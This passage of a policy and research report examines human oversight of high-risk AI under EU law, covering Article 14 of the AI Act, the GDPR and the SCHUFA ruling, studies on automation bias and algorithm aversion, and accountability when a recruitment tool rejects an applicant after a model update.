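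Article 14 probably does not require synergy, since its stated aim is to reduce risk, not to get the best possible decisions. But oversight can hardly be effective if it causes more harmful errors than it removes. The chain would struggle to find out whether its oversight does this, because it never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Who must be able to stop what

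Article 14(4)(e) gives the people who oversee a system the power to intervene or stop it, but does not specify how much they must be able to stop. If the CV tool runs on its supplier's servers, a recruiter might be able to halt the ranking for one vacancy, while a personnel director could suspend the tool across the chain. Only the supplier could switch it off for all its customers. Few companies would let a single recruiter shut down hiring at 500 stores, and proportionality does not seem to require it. But she needs a quick way to reach someone who can, and the deployer relies on this to meet its own duty to suspend a dangerous system.

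Stopping a system can also cause harm. A diabetic whose insulin pump shuts down completely will become seriously ill within hours, so a "safe state" for the pump may mean returning to a fixed dose that a doctor set in advance.

### Systems that act faster than people

A person can prevent harm in real time only if the time needed to notice a problem, decide and act is shorter than the time until the harm occurs:

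t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Suppose an AI system protects part of an electricity grid. An alert appears after 2 seconds, an engineer needs 20 seconds to judge it, and her command takes effect 3 seconds later, so intervening takes 25 seconds in total. That is fast enough if an overloaded cable takes ten minutes to overheat, but too slow if the system has to disconnect a short circuit within a tenth of a second.

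On a strict reading of Article 14, nobody may sell the second system for such a use, because no one can override its output in time. On a more lenient reading, people can oversee it by setting its limits beforehand, deciding when to switch it on, and reviewing and reversing what it has done. The lenient reading fits the text better, since oversight must be proportionate to autonomy and context. The strict reading would also have the absurd result of ruling out emergency functions that protect people by reacting faster than people can.

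This argument does not apply to every fast system. Software can reject a job applicant in a tenth of a second, but hiring does not require that speed. If the supplier holds rejections for two days, a recruiter has time to look at them.

### What the draft European standard covers

The European Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), these will be separate from the guidelines on classification. A European standard is due to provide more technical detail. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply.

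The draft is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the standard is to cover every sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The table of contents published by DIN includes headings on most of the points that Article 14 leaves open:

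| Open point | Headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Forms of oversight | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring |
| Speed | Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention |
| Overseers' capacity | Overload and conflict; review of oversight assignments |
| Automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
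| Control over outputs | Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition, each under its own heading |
| Measures left to the deployer | Conditions and documentation; limitations on residual risk |
| Biometric identification | Technical prevention of unreviewed outputs; independence of reviewers |

The drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for a person to intervene, and they treat this as something the standard should cover. The separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output are also useful, because a tool might allow the first two but not the third. In ordinary usage, a recruiter disregards a score by ignoring it, overrides it by entering her own decision, and reverses it by undoing a rejection already sent.

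Testing for automation bias could also make Article 14 easier to enforce. A provider can show test results to a supervisory authority, whereas an on-screen warning is evidence only that the provider displayed it. But a heading does not set a pass mark or a maximum reaction time, and the drafters may still change the text in response to comments.

### The Spanish supervisor's guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, took a firmer position before the draft appeared. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, dated 10 December 2025, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. It advises against full automation with later human correction, because the damage to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. Whatever the arrangement, the deployer must be able to deactivate the system immediately, and may have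 a continuity plan for the system's work.

The guide calls this later correction "human on the loop". The High-Level Expert Group had used the phrase for live monitoring, so a company that follows one document can misread the other. The guide also refers readers to Part 1 of the standard for human oversight. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, still did so in February, but DIN now lists Part 1 as "Logging".

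AESIA's preference for approval makes sense for its example of public aid, where a family can wait for an official to check the amount that the system proposes. It is less convincing for the guide's other example, a smart insulin pump, where a doctor validates or adjusts the next dose before the patient takes it. Many automated insulin systems adjust the dose every five minutes, and no doctor could approve each adjustment. A doctor could instead set safe limits, receive alerts and review the results regularly. The draft standard's three categories of measures seem better suited to this, although none of them is called approval.

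The guide is most useful on automation bias. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer records whether the overseers notice. A supplier could plant 20 wrong scores among 200 test applications. If a recruiter catches only six, the chain learns before it starts using the tool that she needs more training, more time or a better display. AESIA limits the mode to test environments, since a planted error in real use could harm someone. But people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are at work.

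AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposals and the person's final decisions. If those records show that a recruiter accepted all of the last 2,000 proposals, the chain has a reason to investigate, though the proposals may have been good.

### When a human decision counts under the GDPR

Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says organisations planning human oversight can take cues from the GDPR. However, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do with a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person really took part in a particular decision.

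Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

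A company could try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The CJEU made this harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

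The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it did not know how the score was calculated. A nominal human decision at the bank therefore does not take the score outside Article 22.

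The Court did not say how strong the influence must be. A bank that refuses 99 of 100 applicants with poor scores is close to the facts of the case, but a bank that refuses 70 of them after reading their files may not be. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

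The supermarket chain could therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. Its recruiter can see all 300 applicants and override any score, but she looks only at the top five, so the software alone has in effect rejected the other 295. The chain would need one of the GDPR's three exceptions for those rejections. Relying on consent is doubtful because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse to give it, and automation is not strictly necessary if recruiters could read 300 CVs in 20 hours.

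The European Commission proposed to relax this rule in November 2025. Under its amendment to Article 22, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The amendment is one of the GDPR proposals still under negotiation in July 2026. Unless the amendment becomes law, the chain's safest course is to have a recruiter read the other 295 CVs before it rejects anyone.

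## Whether human oversight improves decisions

Oversight makes decisions more accurate only if overseers correct more errors than they introduce. That depends on how often the system errs and on the overseers' skill.

### A simple model

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and gets a share e of them wrong. The overseer corrects a share h of the wrong answers and overturns a share f of the right ones. Afterwards, the errors consist of the wrong answers she missed, e(1 − h), and the right answers she spoiled, (1 − e)f. The final error rate is:

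E = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an overseer corrects half of a system's wrong answers and overturns 5% of its right ones. If the system errs in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, she corrects 500 of those errors but introduces 450 new ones among the 9,000 right answers. That leaves 950 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%.

Now suppose the supplier improves the system until it errs in only 5% of cases. The same overseer corrects 250 of the 500 wrong answers and wrongly overturns 475 of the 9,500 right ones, which leaves 725 errors, or 7.25%. People are better off than they were with the old system, but the new system would make only 500 errors without her.

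Oversight lowers the error rate when E is smaller than e, which means that eh must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the break-even condition in two forms:

h / f > (1 − e) / e, or e > f / (f + h)

This overseer improves decisions only when the system's error rate is above the break-even point of 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9.1%. Below that rate, she makes them worse.

| System's error rate | h must be more than | If h is 50%, f must be below | Final error rate if h is 50% and f is 5% |
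|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times f | 12.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 9 times f | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 19 times f | 2.6% | 7.25% |
| 1% | 99 times f | 0.5% | 5.45% |

As the system approaches perfection, the final error rate approaches f, because almost every override is then a mistake.

A company can also judge oversight by its overrides alone. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the total number of cases. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for replacing answers chosen by majority vote. With yes-or-no answers, every override either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong, so oversight improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example, 53% of overrides were correct with the old system and 34% with the new one.

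In practice, h and f change with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. The errors that remain in a good system may also be the hardest to spot. Both effects lower h. But an overseer who learns to trust a better system may also overturn fewer right answers, which lowers f, so the net effect is uncertain.

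A company can avoid much of the problem by giving the overseer only doubtful cases. Suppose the system that errs in 5% of cases handles 10,000 and flags the 1,000 it rates least certain, of which 300 are wrong. If the overseer reviews only these, she corrects 150 errors and wrongly changes 35 of the 700 correct answers. That leaves 385 errors, or 3.85%, compared with 7.25% if she reviews everything. This works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the EDPS warns against assuming that it can.

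### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

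The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

For example, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was four more errors per 100 cases than the AI made by itself. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI made by itself. In the model's terms, e was 27% in both tasks, so h had to be at least 2.7 times f. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

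If so, the AI Act is right to require competent overseers, but that requirement becomes harder to meet as AI improves. Companies have the most reason to buy a system when it outperforms their staff, which is also when their staff are most likely to make its results worse.

Results varied widely, and nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles oversight under the Act, but most of the experiments used a single measure of accuracy and had none of the pressures of a real workplace. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that, despite the average loss, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

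Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one, 192 people without specialist knowledge answered difficult questions with the help of a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the other, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

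They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with AI had outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The participants probably owed part of their success to knowledge that the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge, and current models have far more of it than GPT-4 had in 2023.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best-known success of people working with AI comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly received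 the all-clear. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, but it does not show that radiologists improve on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. Without such a group, nobody can tell how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected or how many of its correct results they overturned.

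The trial also used AI to replace some of the usual human reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent scans with a low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and only high-risk scans to two. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Results improved even though people did less of the reading, but two radiologists still read the scans where a second look was most likely to matter.

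Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing what the radiologist adds. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. On these figures, adding the radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found by about 6%, though the margins of error overlap. But the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, so they were giving an independent opinion, not overseeing the AI. Scans that the AI flagged also went to a conference where radiologists made the final decision, so the "AI alone" results still involved human review.

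### Overseers of a discriminatory system

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-step experiment.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how many points to pay back.

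The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on this data. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI left out both characteristics.

Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of the two kinds of AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

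Professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because professionals partly overrode it to suit their own preferences.

The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the marks it gave for gender and nationality. Participants still followed it no less than the fair AI, which suggests that awareness of a system's flaws is not enough.

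The professionals did not follow either AI blindly. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than if they had tossed a coin. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore blame algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. Their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows what this reluctance cost:

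| Average result | People without AI | People with AI | If they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic AI (sums solved) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI (sums solved) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The last column probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers trained it on the applicant data and did not test it on other people. The task was also artificial. Professionals chose applicants based on six facts about each and could not ask questions or read a CV, so they had little chance to use the knowledge that might make a real recruiter a good overseer. Without AI, they did no better than picking applicants at random.

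Participants deferred to AI much more in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. They chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. People followed AI to different degrees in the two experiments, but in both, a biased recommendation shifted their decisions in the direction of the bias.

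### When people defer too much

Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

Automation bias is harder to identify outside experiments. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its assessment in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may have been right in most of those cases. To find out, an auditor would need to know how many of the accepted assessments were wrong and how often the officers' changes improved the other 5%.

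Explanations might seem an obvious remedy, since an overseer who can see the reasons for a result should be able to tell when they are bad. The evidence is mixed:

- Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.
- In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians who were choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with explanations that were limited but easy to understand, according to the EDPS.
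- Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from a correct answer.

These findings are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. A recruiter who reads "Minus 15 points for a two-year gap" can check a particular line of the CV. "Limited leadership potential" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing to look up. In the model, a checkable explanation raises h, while a merely persuasive one lowers both h and f because the recruiter accepts more of the system's answers, right or wrong. If the system is good, this can look like an improvement even though she catches fewer mistakes.

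Whether overseers see a system's output before or after making their own judgement may matter more than the explanation they are given. The EDPS suggests that they record their own judgement first, and that their training include examples of the system's failures. Both measures take time, and companies often buy these systems to save time.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken, each with an example. Some of the examples involve systems that are not AI, but the people who supervised them faced the same difficulties.

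| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions it was designed for | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Wrong suggestions misled the 27 radiologists |
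| Decisions are not automated if a person supervises them | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers to the English exams regulator could not change its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override the plane's automatic controls |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job centre staff had too much work and too little guidance to correct how software classified jobseekers |
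| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations misled clinicians choosing antidepressants |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Doctors lacked the time and information to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe cancer treatment advice |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in how to interpret a domestic violence score |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
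| Overseers have the right intentions | Australian officials under pressure to meet targets sent out automated debt notices without proper review |

These cases show that h and f depend on much more than the overseer, although a list of failures, picked by the EDPS to make a point, cannot show how often oversight fails. The Australian officials had the power and knowledge to stop wrong debt notices, but their managers rewarded them for volume. Some Polish managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. More attentive staff would have changed little in either case.

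In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS also cites, pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this an impossible task. Her claim is too strong for AI whose mistakes a person can recognise, such as a misread date, but it fits a system that finds patterns in data that no one could check by hand.

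One of the EDPS's proposals, planting errors for people to catch, would let companies measure part of the problem. At airports, software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells security staff at once whether they caught them. The share they catch estimates h during real work. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, would allow planted errors only in test environments, but airports avoid the danger by revealing each fake immediately. Recruiters could be tested the same way with fictional applicants, who can't be harmed by a mistake.

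### Whether oversight rules can do harm

If human oversight often fails, a law that requires it may do harm, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide. The policies then used this oversight to justify algorithms that governments might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. This gives the public a false sense of security, and the overseers can be blamed for errors.

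The IBM Watson case fits Green's argument. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers relied on doctors to catch bad advice. An organisation that expects people to catch a system's errors also has less reason to look for those errors before putting the system into use.

The AI Act avoids the crudest form of this mistake because oversight does not replace a provider's other duties. But the argument still applies to borderline cases. If tests show that a CV tool is barely accurate enough, its provider can cite the recruiter as the safeguard against the remaining risk, even without evidence that recruiters catch the tool's errors.

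Green would require organisations to prove, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned. They would then need democratic approval. The evidence requirement suits the AI Act well, because a provider could measure h and f in a trial before selling its tool. Democratic approval makes sense for a welfare agency but is hard to imagine for a supermarket's hiring software.

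Laux and Ruschemeier accept the aim of Article 14 but criticise how it treats automation bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the legislative history gives no reason for this. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, which was the main problem in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In the model's terms, lawmakers worried about a low h but overlooked a high f.

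Laux and Ruschemeier point out that too many overrides are less of a legal risk to a provider than too few, so a provider may design its system to make overseers doubt it, for example by displaying warnings about its reliability. The deployer and the affected people then bear the consequences when overseers overturn correct results. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest a more charitable reading, in which lawmakers deliberately preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines. That preference is defensible, but lawmakers never stated it.

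Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness is the right target. A shorter shift can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a provider may treat displaying a notice as enough to meet the duty. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the measures must work. They want the European standards to refer to current research on how people interact with AI, so that the duty covers other biases and changes with the evidence.

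Even then, experts could not tell from a single bad decision that an overseer was biased, so they would have to look for signs such as a long run of approvals a few seconds apart.

The model works only if people agree on which outputs are wrong, and in questions of fairness they may not. Suppose a provider promises that its tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and it selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but a court might see no discrimination in such small numbers. A recruiter who lets the result stand would then have missed an error by the provider's standard but made a sound decision by the court's.

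### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and still argue that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on fairness under the Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. Human oversight may be worthwhile even if it makes the average decision slightly worse, because it can catch rare disasters, let people contest decisions and help ensure they are treated with respect.

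The model counts all errors equally, so it can understate the value of an overseer who catches rare disasters. If a system errs in 1% of cases, the overseer from the first example corrects 50 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 495. Her work is still worthwhile if each error she corrects is more than ten times as harmful as each one she introduces. That is plausible when she prevents missed cancers but causes extra scans. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise think people may be worth keeping in fields such as radiology and bail, where they could prevent rare but very harmful errors.

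It is less plausible when both kinds of error do similar harm, as when a recruiter shortlists one applicant at another's expense. Even then, someone has to notice if the system breaks down. Suppose the CV tool normally gets 2% of cases wrong, but a faulty update raises this to 60% for a day. Checking every case would cut that day's error rate to 32%, but would raise the rate on every normal day from 2% to 5.9%. It would reduce errors overall only if the tool broke down on more than about one day in eight. A person who monitors the overall pattern and stops the tool when it goes wrong offers the same protection without changing correct results to wrong ones while the tool is working normally.

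Contestability also calls for a different kind of oversight from routine approval. If a system errs in 100 of 10,000 cases and nobody can reopen them, all 100 wrong decisions stand. Suppose instead that 60 of the people affected complain, along with 240 people whose decisions were right. The same overseer corrects 30 of the 60 errors but wrongly changes 12 of the 240 correct decisions, which leaves 82 wrong decisions in total. If she reviewed all 10,000 cases with the same error rates, there would be 545. Complaints help because errors are more common among contested cases, and because the person who complains may have information that the system lacks. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, gives the example of a loan applicant whose income has changed because of parental benefits, which an algorithm may overlook but a human analyst can take into account. However, the 40 people who received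 wrong decisions and did not complain get no help, and they may be the ones who know least about their rights.

Respect for people's dignity is the hardest of these purposes to measure. Someone who loses a job opportunity or a loan may reasonably want a person to have considered their case, even if the result would have been the same. But a recruiter who approves a rejection after 24 seconds has hardly considered the applicant's case. Human judgement can also be disrespectful. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overrode the fair AI partly to favour applicants of their own nationality. An Italian applicant who lost out in this way would have been treated more fairly without the human decision.

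## Who is accountable when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

Several companies have contributed to a bad rejection by the time a recruiter approves it. The AI Act gives each of them duties, but they owe most of these to their customers and to supervisory authorities. An applicant who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

### A rejection after a model update

Suppose it is March 2028, so the high-risk rules apply. The supermarket chain's supplier now scores CVs with a large language model owned by another company, the model provider. The model provider installs an update, after which the model gives lower scores to people who have taken parental leave. The next day, a woman whose CV would previously have scored 66 gets 41. She misses the five-person shortlist, where the lowest score is 63. A recruiter who has 24 seconds per applicant approves her rejection along with 294 others.

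| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | Likely answer to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53) | "We have never assessed a job applicant." |
| Supplier | Manage risks, enable logging, run a quality system and assess conformity (Articles 9, 12, 17 and 43) | "The tool passed our tests before the update." |
| Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the tool and keep its logs (Article 26) | "We used the tool as instructed." |
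| Recruiter | None of her own | "I had 24 seconds." |

All four answers may be true. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

### What the model provider must share

Under Article 53, the model provider must prepare two sets of documents. The fuller set, described in Annex XI, is for the AI Office and national authorities. The shorter set, described in Annex XII, is for companies that build the model into their own systems. Both include the origin of the training data, but only the fuller set includes the reasons for the main design choices and the methods for detecting bias in the data.

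In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to examine what this division means for recruitment. They considered a system that uses a third party's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The system's supplier is legally responsible for its compliance but is entitled only to general information about the model, so it may lack the evidence it needs for its own conformity assessment. If it does, the employer has more trouble overseeing the tool, and applicants are less well protected.

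The EU's code of practice for model providers includes a documentation form, but it is voluntary, and Punzi and colleagues find that it leaves most of these gaps open.

They also developed a toolkit, HR-RAI, which breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions. One question is which features of a candidate the supplier assumes will predict job performance. To answer it, the supplier could remove one item at a time from a set of CVs and record how the scores change. Another is whether faults in a third party's system could cause errors, and the suggested evidence includes version control and a fallback. A supplier that had worked through both questions would have had a good chance of catching the parental leave problem. With an open model, it could also examine the scoring inside the model.

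The toolkit gives engineers and lawyers a common list, but Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated it in user studies, and no job applicants helped design it. One of its questions also refers to Article 10(5), on sensitive data, which the AI Omnibus replaced with Article 4a.

The information gap is smaller than Annex XII alone suggests, because the annex lists only the minimum that the model provider must disclose. Article 53 also requires the provider to give the supplier a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits and enable it to meet its own duties, subject to trade secret protection. The supplier can also test the model by changing the input. If it scored 500 pairs of CVs that differed only in a period of parental leave, an average difference of 25 points within pairs would reveal the problem. However, the supplier would not learn the cause, and the result would hold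 only until the next update.

The supplier most needs to know when the model changes. Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the model provider to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will get. The AI Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, now names AI models explicitly in this provision and allows authorities to fine companies that breach it. A good contract would require notice before each update and continued access to the old version for comparison. A small supplier may struggle to get such terms from a large model provider. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they will be voluntary, and Punzi and colleagues report that none have appeared yet.

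Supervision is divided too. The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises the CV tool, unless the same corporate group makes both. The Commission has begun to use its powers over model providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A fall in the CV tool's scores for parents who apply to supermarkets will probably get less attention than those incidents.

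### The supplier's records

The supplier has the longest list of duties. Its risk management under Article 9 must continue for as long as the tool is in use, so it should have planned for the model to change.

Article 12 requires the tool to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later trace risks and monitor how it works. The article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including who checked each match, but not for recruitment. The supplier therefore has to decide whether the log shows which version of the model scored each applicant. Without the version, nobody could easily connect the 41 points with the update.

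Article 17 requires the supplier to have a quality management system with written procedures for testing, data, changes to the tool and incident reports. The system must also include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. This framework should name the person who had to approve the new model version, but the applicant has no right to see it. The Omnibus allows most small and medium-sized companies to meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before.

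According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider must use an outside body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out the three checks in the internal procedure. The provider verifies that its quality system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and later monitoring match the documentation.

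The supplier must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. An unplanned model update that makes the tool discriminate against parents very likely qualifies. If it does, the supplier cannot defend itself by claiming that the tool passed its tests before the update.

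### Whether self-assessment is enough

Critics object that a company with a product to sell is a poor judge of whether that product is lawful. The company can choose a weak test, interpret the results generously and declare that the product complies. No outsider has to check its documentation before the tool starts rejecting people.

The defence of self-assessment is that outsiders can check it later. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a tool off the market. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Equality bodies can also obtain documents, although since the Omnibus they request them through the market surveillance authority. These powers give suppliers a reason to assess themselves honestly, and self-assessment spares good suppliers the cost and delay of an outside assessment.

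That reason is stronger when an inspection is more likely. Suppose the supplier has a turnover of €20 million and could save €300,000 by not repeating its bias tests. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which here is €600,000. If the fine were the only penalty, skipping the tests would save money on average unless the chance of receiving the maximum fine were at least one in two. An order to withdraw the tool would cost the supplier much more, so it is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

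Some people in the industry share this view. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Eleven thought that compliance relied too heavily on good faith. Participants described fines as a risk that companies often accept, and some thought that banning an activity would have more effect. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and interviewed them before the high-risk rules applied, so the interviews are evidence of how compliance can fail, but not of how often it does.

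The same interviews also weaken the case for outside assessment. Participants said that companies pay the auditors who certify them and sometimes discuss the findings with those auditors before the official report. Two of the 15 participants described financial pressure on auditors to approve. A paid assessor can therefore share some of the supplier's incentives, though assessors under the Act must meet independence rules.

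Self-assessment is hardest to defend for systems that judge people. When a lift door injures someone, the victim knows it and an investigator can examine the door. A wrongly rejected applicant usually receives the same email as other rejected applicants. She does not know she has reason to complain, so the authority cannot rely on complaints to find faulty systems.

Authorities could make up for this by testing tools themselves. EU market surveillance law lets them obtain products under a cover identity, so an inspector could submit pairs of fictional CVs to a recruitment tool. If self-assessment still proves inadequate, the Commission can require outside assessment for the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law, after considering whether there are enough qualified assessors. Until authorities regularly test tools this way, the critics have the better argument on recruitment.

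### The chain's duties, and when it takes on the supplier's

The supermarket chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The European Commission also notes that a deployer must ensure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the chain wrote a job description that favours uninterrupted careers, it shares responsibility for the low score.

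Once the chain discovers that the tool penalises parental leave, it must do more than correct one application. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, including the ban on sex discrimination, can be a "serious incident" under the Act. The chain must immediately report such an incident to the supplier and then to the authority, and must suspend the tool if it is dangerous.

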